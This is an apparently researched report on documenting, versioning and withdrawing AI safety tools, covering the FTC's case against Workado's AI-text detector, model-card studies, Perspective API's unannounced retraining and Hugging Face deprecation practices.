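| August 2024 | Workado stops offering the subscription |
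| April 2025 | The FTC announces a proposed settlement |
| August 21, 2025 | The FTC issues the final order |

Workado presumably used a different model at first, since its detector was available about six months before the repository existed. In October 2023, its website described the detector's accuracy as newly improved, so the company may have switched models that summer.

### Why 53% was not the accuracy

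When the FTC announced the case, it said independent testing showed an "accuracy rate" of just 53% on general-purpose content. One of its officials said the product "did no better than a coin toss." But 53.2% was the detector's recall, the share of AI-written texts that it caught. Its accuracy, which also counts the human-written texts it classified correctly, was as high as 74.5%. The model's own developers did the testing, so it was independent only of Workado.

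The two figures also make it possible to estimate the false positive rate. If they come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, accuracy is the average of recall (R) and the share of human texts passed:

accuracy = (R + 1 − F) / 2

Solving for F gives a false positive rate of 4.2%. The same calculation works for the academic results on the model's card.

| Measure | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
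|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| Recall | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 3.3% | 4.2% |

On this estimate, the detector wrongly flagged human writing only slightly more often outside its domain, but the share of AI-written texts it missed rose from 0.3% to 46.8%. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of the human texts. If one text in ten were AI-written, about 58% of the detector's flags would be correct, compared with 10% for a coin toss.

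The distinction doesn't make Workado's claim accurate, since 74.5% is also far below 98.3%, but it does change who had most reason to worry. The FTC mentions students wrongly accused of cheating, whereas the published tests mainly show the detector passing AI-written text as human. A marketer checking whether other detectors would flag some AI-written copy could easily have received a green result for text that was entirely machine-written.

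The FTC was more careful in its complaint and in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). The complaint compares the detector to a coin toss only for AI-written copy, and the *Analysis* applies the 53% figure only to AI-generated text. But journalists and customers are more likely to read a press release than either document.

None of these figures measures performance on marketing copy. The students' training sets consisted of research abstracts and Wikipedia introductions, so their non-academic test probably used Wikipedia text. The FTC's inference that the detector would do about as badly on marketing copy is plausible, but the complaint doesn't describe any test on such text.

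### What the card disclosed

The students published 12 detectors on their account, all with the same card, which covers models for Wikipedia text, academic text and a mixture of the two. A developer could have learned a lot from the card about the academic detector, but not how badly it did on other writing.

| Information | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Academic purpose | Repository name and thesis title |
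| Training on 20,000 research abstracts | Card |
| 98.2% accuracy on abstracts, marked as in-domain | Card |
| Results on non-academic text | Outside the card, which links to the thesis and a page of metrics |
| Advice against non-academic use | Not on the card |

The card has no section on limitations or intended use. Its only explicit warning is about a technical setting that can make some of the other detectors give wrong answers. The table heading "In-domain performance" is a warning of sorts, but only to readers who know that a model can do much worse on unfamiliar text.

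Other parts of the page make the detector look more general than it is. Its machine-readable tags include "ai-detection" but not the word "academic". Of the five sample texts that visitors can try, only two are academic. Two others are Wikipedia-style passages, and one is a joke about being human.

The shared card may explain some of Workado's errors. The Wikipedia training it describes was for the students' other detectors, and it doesn't list blog posts as training data. The card also gives a different accuracy for this model than the advertised 98.3%. It lists 98.3% as the precision of a different academic detector, although Workado may have taken its figure from the linked results.

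The account andreas122001 edited the card of its *roberta-academic-detector* (2023) eight times on May 7, 2023, five times on May 21 and once on February 2, 2024, according to the edit history. The first 13 edits came before Workado started selling subscriptions. The dates don't show what changed in February, but the account also edited the card of its *roberta-wiki-detector* (2023) on all three days. The February edit was therefore probably a change to text the two cards share, not a response to Workado's use of the academic model.

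### How the documentation became evidence

Workado put the students' detector in a product it wasn't suited to, despite their documentation. The company ignored the word "academic" in the detector's name and advertised training data that the students had never used for this model.

The same documentation made the misuse much easier to prove. The FTC could compare the advertised training data with the real data, and the advertised accuracy with published tests on two kinds of text. If the students had released only the weights and a headline score, the FTC could still have argued that Workado lacked evidence for its claim. But to show that the claim was probably false, it would have needed to test the detector or find someone who had.

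The FTC did not issue its final order until 14 months after the advertised claims ended and a year after Workado stopped offering the subscription. A public record of failures may deter other companies, but it did not help the customers who had already paid.

### What the order requires

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may make claims about how well any of its products detects AI-generated content only if the claims aren't misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. The order covers images as well as text and lasts 20 years.

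Workado must also keep records of the tests behind its claims, including:

- the test data, its sources and the mix of human and AI-written items
- the steps taken to avoid overlap between training and test data
- the reasons why the test data suits the product's expected uses
- statistical analyses, such as tables of correct and incorrect verdicts.

With these records, a deployer could answer most of the questions they ought to ask about a detector. However, Workado only has to keep the records, not publish them.

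Workado must file a compliance report after one year and annually for three more years. The FTC says each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. The order doesn't require Workado to pay a fine for its original claims, issue refunds, or withdraw the detector. Workado admitted the facts needed to establish the FTC's jurisdiction but neither admitted nor denied the other allegations.

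Workado also had to email its subscribers within 180 days, by February 17, 2026. The FTC wrote the email, which includes Workado's claim of 98% accuracy and the FTC's view that Workado lacked proof. The email doesn't mention that the model was trained on academic text or give either of its scores on non-academic text. It ends with the hope that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing."

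A subscriber who read the email would therefore know to distrust the old accuracy figure but wouldn't know the correct one. They might reasonably guess that it was 95%. The order doesn't require notifying people who used the free version, even though it had been available for longer.

The FTC seems to have considered requiring a public notice. Its analysis for public comment describes a provision requiring Workado to post a summary of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed order (the FTC's *Decision and Order*, 2025) nor the final order contains that provision, although both name it in a definition. The provision may be left over from an earlier draft.

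EPIC (2025), a privacy research center in Washington, asked the FTC to require independent testing because ordinary customers can't check a company's accuracy claims themselves. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for independent testing, and wanted Workado to say on its website how well its tools work. The FTC declined both requests, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough and that Workado's evidence could include independent tests.

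The order may still improve the advertising of detectors. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* concludes that Workado must repeat its tests whenever it makes a claim. The order itself requires only evidence of sufficient "timeliness", but an old test would be weak support for a claim about new chatbots, so Workado would probably need to test again in practice. It could also avoid the expense by making no claims about accuracy, which would leave customers with less information than before.

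### How developers choose models

Workado is a single, extreme case. Studies of how people choose models help show whether a better model card would reach more typical developers, though most of these studies are small.

*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers. They discounted companies' claims about their own models, and one ranked third-party companies above the model's maker but below peers. Participants also doubted the reliability of public leaderboards but kept consulting them.

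Eight people are too few to show how common this is. Even if they were a random sample, the true share who rely mainly on peers could be from 47% to almost 100%. The eight were also academic researchers choosing general language models, and a company choosing a toxicity classifier may have fewer colleagues to ask.

If developers rely on peers' recommendations, a warning can reach people who never open the model card, because someone who has read it may tell them. The same habit can also keep a bad tool in use, because a colleague who recommended a detector two years ago may not have reread the card and seen a warning added since.

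Some participants also tested models on their own data, which offers better protection than a model card. Others settled for a model that was "good enough". That can be sensible for a chatbot whose mistakes are easy to see, but it is riskier for a safety tool because its misses are hard to notice.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) is closer to a product team's situation. It draws on interviews with 12 practitioners who reuse models from Hugging Face and describes how they choose them. They faced three main problems: missing information about models, discrepancies, and risks in the models. This is some evidence that developers look for information that publishers leave out, but the interviews can't show how often that information would lead them to reject a model.

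Developers may also want documentation mainly to help them get a model running, rather than to learn about its errors. *When Models Meet Users* lists poor documentation among the problems that often keep people from adopting models, along with access restrictions, difficult deployment and hardware limits. Its recommendations include tested examples, lists of required software and instructions organized by task. A developer has to give up or find help when a model won't run, but may never notice a missing limitations section if the model runs.

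The academic detector's model card helpfully named the software that gave the most consistent results, so a company could get the model working without learning where it failed.

A larger study, *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), looked for a link between documentation and popularity. It used ChatGPT to grade model cards among the 15,000 most popular models, measuring popularity by downloads, likes and number of dependents. The top 1,000 had significantly better documentation than the bottom 1,000 (p < 0.01).

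At one point the study cites this as support for the idea that documentation influences which models people select, but it also notes that the relationship may not be causal. For example, large organizations have the resources to produce both good models and good documentation. The p-value does not measure the size of the difference.

### Studies of people who write cards and people who read them

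A warning can keep a tool out of a product only if the publisher writes it and a developer acts on it. Researchers can more easily measure whether publishers write warnings, because they can examine the model cards.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) assesses how publishers document their models and studies how to nudge them into writing better model cards. The researchers sampled 50 cards from Hugging Face, 20 of them from the 100 most-downloaded models, along with 28 cards for companies' models and others from the code-sharing site GitHub. For comparison, they included 30 model repositories whose documentation didn't mention model cards.

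The Norwegian students had already run the relevant tests, so a similar nudge, asking for results on unfamiliar text, might have led them to put the 53.2% figure on the card. A study of card authors can't show whether Workado would then have chosen another model.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested 235 readers: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. They worked with either a short card or a longer report on the risks and benefits of AI uses, and the researchers rated the participants' emails.

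On average, all three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card than with the longer report. Developers took about six minutes with the card and almost eight with the report, although individual times varied widely. They rated the card's usability 67 out of 100 and the report's 59. Even so, only 58% of developers preferred the card.

This is good evidence that presentation affects how well people use information about risk. It supports putting a detector's error rates in a short table near the top of its card instead of in a linked thesis. But the researchers gave participants the document and a task that required reading it. A developer choosing a model can skip the card, and often has a deadline and a line of code that already works.

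Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 models in real conditions, but they measured downloads rather than what people built. None of these studies was a controlled test of whether a warning about a safety tool's errors changes which tool developers deploy.

### The case that warnings work

The Workado case is weak evidence against warnings because the model card barely contained one. According to the FTC, Workado used the published test results, so somebody at the company had probably read part of the documentation. If the card had said "misses 47% of AI-written text outside academia" directly below the 98.2% figure, that person would almost certainly have seen it.

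When a developer reads a model card, sees that a detector won't suit the product and chooses another, no complaint or news story follows. The public record therefore consists almost entirely of cases in which warnings failed or were missing, so warnings would appear ineffective even if most developers heeded them.

Publishers' warnings may also be more credible than their praise. The researchers in *The Trust Paradox* distrusted companies because companies promote their own products. That reason doesn't apply when a publisher admits that its detector misses half of what it should catch.

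Finally, a clear warning increases the legal risk of carelessness. After the Workado case, a company's lawyers have a reason to check that its advertising matches the model card, even if its engineers never read the card. But this only works if regulators bring enough cases for companies to take the risk seriously.

### The case that warnings fail

Workado could have told that the model was unsuitable for its product from the model's name and training data. The company ignored both, so one more sentence on the model card might have made no difference.

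Sellers of detectors also have an incentive to leave warnings out. They benefit from advertising high accuracy, and their customers can't easily check the figure. Customers bear most of the harm from errors, but they see the seller's website and not the model card. Workado's subscribers had no obvious way of knowing that a student project was behind the product, so even an excellent warning on Hugging Face would have reached only Workado.

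Honest developers can also miss a warning if they take a colleague's advice, copy a line of code, or find the tool in a catalog with a shortened description. Even those who know about a problem may not change their behavior. The participants who distrusted leaderboards, for example, continued to use them.

These arguments are stronger for some products than for others. A hospital or school that builds a tool for its own use will suffer from the tool's mistakes, so it has good reason to heed a specific warning if it sees one. The main difficulty is showing these developers the error rates. For companies in Workado's position, a warning is more useful to regulators, competitors and customers than to the developer, and those groups need to see it on the product's own website.

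### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could test this directly by asking developers to build a filter for AI-written marketing copy. Each would choose from several detectors on a mock hub. One would work well on marketing copy, and another would have an excellent score on academic text but miss half of everything else. The researchers would randomly assign developers to see one of four versions of the unsuitable detector's documentation:

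1. The training data and the in-domain score, as on the Norwegian students' card.
2. The same card with a general disclaimer that the model may make mistakes.
3. The same card with the miss rate on non-academic text directly beside the headline score.
4. The third card, plus a notice that appears when the developer's code loads the model and requires confirmation.

The main outcome would be the share of developers who submit a product that uses the unsuitable detector. The researchers should also record who opened the card, who ran a test and what accuracy each developer advertised to customers. The advertised accuracy matters because a developer might read the warning, use the detector anyway and leave the warning out of the product's description.

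Part of this design could follow the *RiskRAG* study, in which participants read either the risk sections of the original model card or a newly generated risk report. They could then change their earlier choice of model and had to explain their final decision. Recording choices before and after a warning would show how many people changed their minds. But some participants in the new trial should be free to ignore the card, because a study that shows everyone the risk text can't measure how many would otherwise have missed it.

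The trial would need more developers than most of the studies above. For a standard test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of developers in the two groups who choose the unsuitable detector. To detect a warning that cut this share from 40% to 25%, the researchers would need about 150 developers in each group, or 600 in total. They would need almost 1,500 in each group to detect a drop from 40% to 35%.

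A second task should use academic abstracts, for which the same detector is a good choice. If developers avoided it there too, the warning would be discouraging its use in general instead of helping them choose the right tool. A general disclaimer might have this effect.

The researchers could also test incentives by paying half of the developers a bonus for building an accurate filter and the other half a bonus for attracting simulated customers who see only the advertised accuracy. If warnings worked only in the first group, better model cards would help organizations that are harmed by their own filters' mistakes but would do little to restrain sellers like Workado.

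A hub could then repeat the comparison with real users. Hiding known error rates from some of them would be wrong, so every group should be able to see the figures, and only the position of the figures or the loading notice should vary. Download counts wouldn't be enough to measure the result, so the hub would need to recruit development teams in advance and ask them several months later which detector their product was running.

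## How a tool changes between versions and how users learn of it

A publisher can update a safety tool by replacing the files in its repository or by releasing the new model in a separate repository. Users can receive replaced files without noticing, but existing users get a model in a new repository only if they change their code.

### Revisions and moving names

In *Hub and Versioning, how to save a new version?*, the user revuze learned from a reply that every upload to a repository already creates a new version. The reply's example had two revisions, both described only as "add model". A repository's history always shows that something changed, but publishers don't have to explain what or why.

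The hub identifies each revision by a commit hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from the contents. Because hashes are hard to remember, Git also allows names. Code loads "main" by default, and the publisher can attach tags such as "v1.0" to particular revisions. A hash always refers to the same files, but "main" moves to the new revision with every upload, and a publisher can move a tag too.

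Hugging Face's download library records in a text file on the user's machine which hash "main" last pointed to. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, if a program requests the latest version of a file and the publisher has changed it, the library downloads the new file and keeps the old one.

Suppose a forum starts one server on Monday and another on Friday, using identical code. If the publisher uploads new weights on Wednesday, the servers will run different classifiers. One may then remove a comment that the other allows, and the forum would not find the cause in its own code.

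A single download can mix files from two revisions. The forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* quotes the code that loads a model in the Transformers library. The code requests the configuration file first, records its commit hash, and then requests the weights. But according to a reply, if the weights aren't already on the machine, the library may request them by the name "main" instead of by the hash. An upload between the two requests could pair an old configuration with new weights. This is presumably rare, and pinning the revision prevents it.

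A repository keeps a history of changes to its files. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) introduced buckets, which are storage without version control, intended for logs, training checkpoints and similar files. A publisher who distributed a tool's weights from a bucket could replace them without leaving a record.

### What pinning protects and what it freezes

A developer pins a model by adding a `revision` setting to the code that loads it. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* notes that a hash must be given in full, not in the seven-character short form that programmers often use.

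Pinning keeps a tool's scores from changing during a study or between a company's tests and its product launch. It also protects against an attacker who takes over a publisher's account and replaces the files. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security problems, warns about unpinned downloads. Its *B615* check also flags code that names "main" or a tag, since an attacker could attach either name to malicious files. Pinning wouldn't have helped the victims of the fake Privacy Filter, who had chosen the wrong repository.

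A tool pinned to an old revision keeps its known faults even after the publisher fixes them. Suppose a guard model misses 30% of harmful prompts and its publisher uploads new weights that miss only 10%. A service that receives 1,000 harmful prompts a day and stays on the old revision will miss 300 a day instead of 100, which adds up to 18,000 more misses over 90 days.

Pinning a revision can also keep users from seeing later warnings. A copy of January's revision includes January's model card. If the publisher adds a warning in March, it will appear on the hub's website but not in the copy on the user's machine. The publisher can't write to the affected users because the hub's download records don't identify them.

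Developers can avoid most of this problem by pinning the tool and checking regularly for new revisions. When one appears, they can run it on a labeled sample of their own data, choose a new threshold if necessary, and then update the pinned hash. A team that will never do this work might be safer with automatic updates, but an untested update is also risky for any tool with a threshold, as Perspective's history shows.

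### Version numbers in model names

In its release checklist, Hugging Face advises publishers to use a separate repository for each variant of a model, partly because each then gets its own web address and download count. Meta put Prompt Guard 2 in a new repository, so a program that loads the first Prompt Guard from its "main" branch will never receive version 2. Developers often have to work out from the repository names whether a tool has a successor.

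*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models from March 2024. In a sample of 384, the names combined parts such as the base model, size and task in 148 different ways. In the full collection, only 3,471 names (6.6%) included a version number. The search was for a "v" followed by digits, so it would have missed names like Llama Guard 3.

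Publishers changed weights far more often than model names suggest. The researchers counted 524,419 changes to weight files, about ten per model. They compare this with the 3,471 version numbers, which would mean that names reflect fewer than 1% of changes. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since a large model's weights may fill several files that all change in one update. According to the abstract, 40.87% of weight changes don't appear in names or documentation, but in the body of the paper that figure is the share of all file changes that involved weights.

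Users may not learn much even from a version number. Under semantic versioning, a convention common in other software, a change in the first number means that an update may break users' programs, while a change in a later number means a compatible improvement or a small repair. Ajibode and colleagues compared models whose names suggested major and minor versions. The major versions had more changes on average, 31 against 10, but the types of change did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that publishers often choose the numbers arbitrarily.

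A change that shifts a safety tool's scores should count as breaking, even if the old code still runs. Users may not notice that an updated filter is letting more threats through, because it returns the same kind of output as before, whereas a crash would get someone's attention.

### The new_version notice

Hugging Face lets publishers link an old model to its replacement. According to its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, the publisher adds a `new_version` field containing the new repository's name to the older model's card. The old page then displays a banner with a link.

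The hub follows chains of successors. In Hugging Face's example, the publisher lists the fourth version of a model called Layla as the successor to the third. If the publisher later lists a fifth version as the successor to the fourth, the third version's page will link directly to the fifth. This saves visitors from clicking through obsolete models, but it can also send them to a tool that does a different job. A publisher might replace an English toxicity classifier with a multilingual one, and later replace that with a guard model that has different categories and no adjustable score. Visitors to the original page would see only the link to the guard model, although the multilingual classifier might suit them better.

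The field has no room for a reason, so the same banner would appear whether the new model is slightly faster or the old one misses half of all threats. Users can't learn from the banner whether they can safely keep the old model, how soon they should switch, or whether their threshold will still work with the new one. The publisher can explain this in the card's free text but isn't required to. Publishers also can't use the field to announce a change within a repository, because there is no second repository to name.

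Other people can propose the notice, but the model's owner has to accept it. In *add metadata for new version*, davanstrien proposed one for another publisher's model, and the owner merged it. victor made a similar proposal in *Point to newer version*, which was ready to merge, but the page shows it still open. Both proposers worked for Hugging Face. If a publisher has abandoned a faulty detector, the notice may therefore never appear, even if a member of the hub's staff has already written it.

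Developers who load a model through code probably won't see the banner. The Transformers code quoted in the forum thread requests the configuration and the weights, but not README.md, which contains the `new_version` field. Since the field is machine-readable, a team could write a check that stops a release when a successor appears. The check would need to read the card on "main", because a pinned copy might predate the notice.

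### Perspective's unannounced retraining

When Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective API, users had no version hash to pin and no notice that a new model had replaced the old one. The rescoring experiment mentioned earlier is from *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023).

Pozzobon and colleagues started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the prompts and measure how toxic its own continuations are. The dataset's creators had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again and counted any score above 0.5 as toxic.

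The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, as about 10,000 became non-toxic and 232 became toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall, but their counts give 46%. The average prompt's score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Perspective's other scores, such as those for profanity and insults, also changed, and its threat scores changed most.

Some of the largest changes were clearly corrections:

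| Text | Score by 2020 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| "They have made assloads of animated shorts," | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The old model had apparently reacted to unfamiliar names and technical terms, so the update would have helped a forum for Indonesian football fans, for example. The last example is less clearly an improvement, since the sentence is crude but insults nobody. These are among the most extreme cases, so they can't show how often the new model was right.

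Changes between versions caused problems when researchers compared old scores with new ones. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, included a toxicity test in which each model wrote five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. HELM kept the Perspective scores from the time of each model's test, so its ranking could combine scores from different versions. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models. The rescoring changed the share of outputs counted as toxic for 13 models and produced 24 changes in rank.

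| Model | Toxic share, original | Toxic share, rescored | Rank, original | Rank, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 0.096 | 0.096 | 30 | 32 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |

A rank of 1 means least toxic. Microsoft's model dropped two places without its own figure changing, because other models' figures fell. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose 12 places on a difference of 1.7 percentage points because the models were so close together. The ranks in the middle of the table were therefore fragile anyway, and the least toxic models hardly moved. But HELM was only about six months old, so even recent comparisons were affected.

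Research on making language models less toxic had a similar problem. Authors often copy older methods' results from earlier papers and score only their own method. If Perspective has become more lenient in the meantime, the new method looks better than it is. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of a method called UDDIA, only a few months after the original paper, the average of the worst score per prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

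Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model as slurs and coded language changed. Jigsaw could have kept the benefit of retraining and avoided most of the confusion by numbering its models and letting researchers keep using old versions for a time. Without version numbers, the best substitute is the date of scoring, which Pozzobon and colleagues ask authors to report.

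### Fixed thresholds on shifting scores

A forum that never compares language models can still be harmed by a silent update, because its threshold was chosen for the old scores. Suppose it removes comments that score above 0.5, and the publisher then improves the classifier:

| Comment | Abusive? | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| B | Yes | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| C | Yes | 0.61 | 0.44 |
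| D | No | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| E | No | 0.30 | 0.12 |

With the old scores, the forum removes all three abusive comments and wrongly removes D. No threshold could have avoided this error without missing C, because D scored higher than C. The new classifier is better because it ranks every abusive comment above every harmless one. But at a threshold of 0.5, the forum now misses C, and its recall falls from 100% to 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch all the abuse with no false alarms.

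Perspective's scores also fell overall. The creators of RealToxicityPrompts had chosen 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, which makes the change easy to see:

| Score | Sentences, original | Sentences, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A moderator with a threshold of 0.75 would have flagged 25,000 of these sentences under the original scores and 5,228 in 2023. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would have flagged about 25,000 again, though not exactly the same sentences. These counts may not carry over to a real forum, which has a different mix of comments. But a moderator who left the threshold at 0.75 would have ended up with a much more permissive filter without choosing to.

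Customers of a hosted service can detect such shifts themselves. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. Similarly, a forum could rescore the same few hundred comments every week. If the scores change, the tool has changed. If moderators have also labeled the comments, the forum can check whether the tool has improved and choose a new threshold on the same day.

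### Policies, category lists and service names

A guard model's verdict depends on its policy text as well as its weights, so pinning the weights doesn't always keep its verdicts the same. Hartmann and colleagues point out that guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let whoever writes the policy prompt define what counts as harmful, and that people version these prompts no more carefully than they version models. If a company's lawyer rewrites the definition of harassment in a shared document, the guard may start blocking different messages, and the reason won't appear in the model's version history.

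Category lists need versions because an update can change what a code means. Suppose a product sends every message marked with code 5 to a crisis team because the fifth category is self-harm. If a new list puts defamation fifth and moves self-harm to sixth, the team will receive messages about defamation instead of those about self-harm, even if the classifier labels every message correctly.

Some hosted services also offer a name that always points to the newest model. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's `omni-moderation-latest`. Customers can tell from the word "latest" that the model may change, but a provider can also point a model family's plain name to a newer model, which customers can't tell from the name.

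Such names are common in software. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, scanned 692 open-source projects that use language models. In 381 of them (55%), at least one call used a name that could later point to a different version, instead of naming a fixed version. The researchers note that the same code can then give different results with no change in the project's history, which complicates debugging and safety reviews.

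The study's scanning program examines one file at a time, so it can miss settings stored elsewhere. In a hand-checked sample, it wrongly flagged 13 cases of this problem and missed 14, so the errors roughly cancel out in the total count. The study covers language models in general, and the share for safety tools could differ. It also found that 44% of projects had calls that didn't set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Temperature can also affect the result from a guard model that writes its verdict in words, and a provider may change the default.

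Chenail-Larcher and colleagues propose sending all calls through one piece of code that accepts only fixed versions. A deployer could keep the threshold, policy text and category list in the same place, so that any change to one leaves a record beside the others. Published test results also need to identify the version tested. Hugging Face's current example of a test-result entry includes a date but no revision, so if a publisher replaces the weights without updating the entry, the page will show the old model's score beside the new model.

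The research group EleutherAI gives a version number to every task in its evaluation harness, a widely used program for testing language models. According to Hartmann and colleagues, contributors raise the number after any breaking change and record the date, a description and a link to the edit. A researcher who sees two scores from different versions of a task therefore knows not to compare them directly. A commit hash is more exact, but it changes even when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, so researchers can't use it to tell whether two results are comparable.

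A publisher could number a guard model's policy in the same way, but would find it harder to decide which edits are breaking. Adding a category is clearly a breaking change. Rewording a sentence may be one too, since Google warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to the wording of its policy. The publisher would have to rerun the tests after each edit to know whether to change the number.

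## How a tool is withdrawn and what happens to the systems that use it

A publisher may decide that a safety tool isn't worth repairing, or may stop maintaining it. On a hub, the mildest response is to add a sentence to the model card, and the most drastic is to delete the repository. Deletion doesn't remove copies on other people's machines, but it can disable a filter that somebody relies on.

### A publisher's options on a hub

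The owner of a Hugging Face repository can edit its card, change its visibility or delete it. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, as of March 2025, making a repository private removes it from other users' search results and stops them from cloning it. Anyone else who visits its address sees "404 - Repo not found". Owners can delete a repository on the website or with the tools described in Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*.

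Gating is less drastic because the model's page stays up, but people have to request access before they can download the files. According to Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalog of models for Dell's customers, users must log in to a Hugging Face account and make the request in a browser.

| Publisher's step | What a new visitor sees | A server that has saved the files | A new server that must download them |
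|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the card | A warning, if they read the card | No change | Loads the tool as before |
| Name a successor | A banner with a link | No change | Loads the old tool |
| Gate the model | A request for access | Can keep running | Fails without an approved account |
| Make it private | A 404 error | Can keep running | Fails |
| Delete it | An error page | Can keep running | Fails |

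The last two columns can apply to the same product at different times. A company might run a guard model for months after the publisher deletes it, then find that an additional server won't start when traffic rises. Other products would fail sooner. Some software packages in Dell's catalog don't contain a model's weights and download them from Hugging Face when they start, so an ordinary restart could make them fail.

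The product's own code determines what happens next. Some programs let every message through when their filter doesn't respond, which engineers call failing open. Others fail closed and block everything until the filter works again. Customers will complain about blocked messages within minutes, but a forum that has failed open may look normal for weeks.

A developer who gets a 404 error can't tell whether the publisher found a serious fault, had a license dispute or was tidying up an old account. A gated model's page can still carry an explanation, although some developers will leave without reading it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who switched models to avoid the old one's license terms and access restrictions.

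Publishers sometimes cannot delete or hide what they have released. The forum thread *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?* describes an organization that published a dataset built partly from other people's data. One of the original owners later withdrew permission, but the organization could not delete the dataset or make it private because it had a DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers use in citations. DataCite's *DOI Persistence* confirms that nobody can delete a DOI once it is registered for public use. If the content behind it is retracted, the most a repository can do is remove the DOI from DataCite's search results.

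Owners can also turn off discussions and proposed edits, which would leave users of a neglected classifier with nowhere on its page to warn one another.

### What survives a deletion

Hugging Face suggests that publishers put quantized versions of a model (compressed copies that need less memory) in separate repositories. Other users also publish quantized and fine-tuned versions, and their repositories stay up when the original publisher deletes its own.

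Companies may have another copy on an internal server. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes a product that manages an organization's own models alongside models from the public hub. Depending on its setup, such a server might keep supplying a faulty classifier to new projects long after the publisher deleted it. Outside catalogs also have their own entries, which can go a long time without an update, as Microsoft's page for the first Prompt Guard shows.

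A publisher can find some of the models derived from its detector. Model cards have a machine-readable field for the base model, from which Hugging Face infers how a model was derived, such as by fine-tuning or quantization. Hugging Face's *Changelog* describes filters that use these relationships, for example to list every quantized model on the hub. Before deleting a detector, its publisher could look up the models that name it as their base and write to their owners. This would miss any model whose publisher left the field empty. The owners would also need to run their own tests, since fine-tuning may have fixed the fault or made it worse.

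If deletion also frees the repository's name, someone else may be able to take it, and old code that uses the name could then load a stranger's files. Developers can protect themselves by pinning the full commit hash, because the download should fail if the new repository doesn't contain that revision. A publisher can avoid the problem by keeping the repository and leaving only a card that explains what happened.

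### No formal status for retired models

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have a formal "deprecated" or "retracted" status. Its settings documentation from March 2025 doesn't include one. *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*, a copy of the hub's client software from October 2025, has properties for disabled and private repositories but not for deprecated or retracted ones. The company's changelog for May and June 2026 lists new filters and account types, but no such status.

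In the July 2024 forum thread *Archiving old model/dataset repositories*, a user proposed an "archive" mode like the one on the code-sharing site GitHub, with links to recommended alternatives. The user belonged to organizations whose older speech-recognition and name-finding models kept attracting people even though better ones were available. The organizations couldn't always delete the old models because people still used them or had cited them in research.

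For now, a publisher can deprecate a tool only by saying so in the card's free text or by using the `new_version` field, which can't hold a reason. A company's software can check automatically for a successor, but it can't reliably detect a retraction in free text because the wording varies. If a publisher concludes that nobody should use any detector of this kind, there is no successor to link to, so the free text is the only option.

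### How package registries warn users

Package registries, the public sites where programmers download software libraries, have dealt with this problem for longer. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, a publisher can deprecate one version of a package or all of them. According to npm's *Deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions*, anyone who installs a deprecated version sees a message in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The publisher writes the message and can use it to recommend an alternative. Deprecating a whole package also removes it from search results on npm's website.

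npm strongly recommends deprecation over removal, because removal breaks other people's projects without warning.

On PyPI, the equivalent for Python, a publisher can "yank" a faulty release. According to the security company Socket, installers then skip that release unless it is the only one that fits the user's request. A project that asks for that exact release can therefore still install it.

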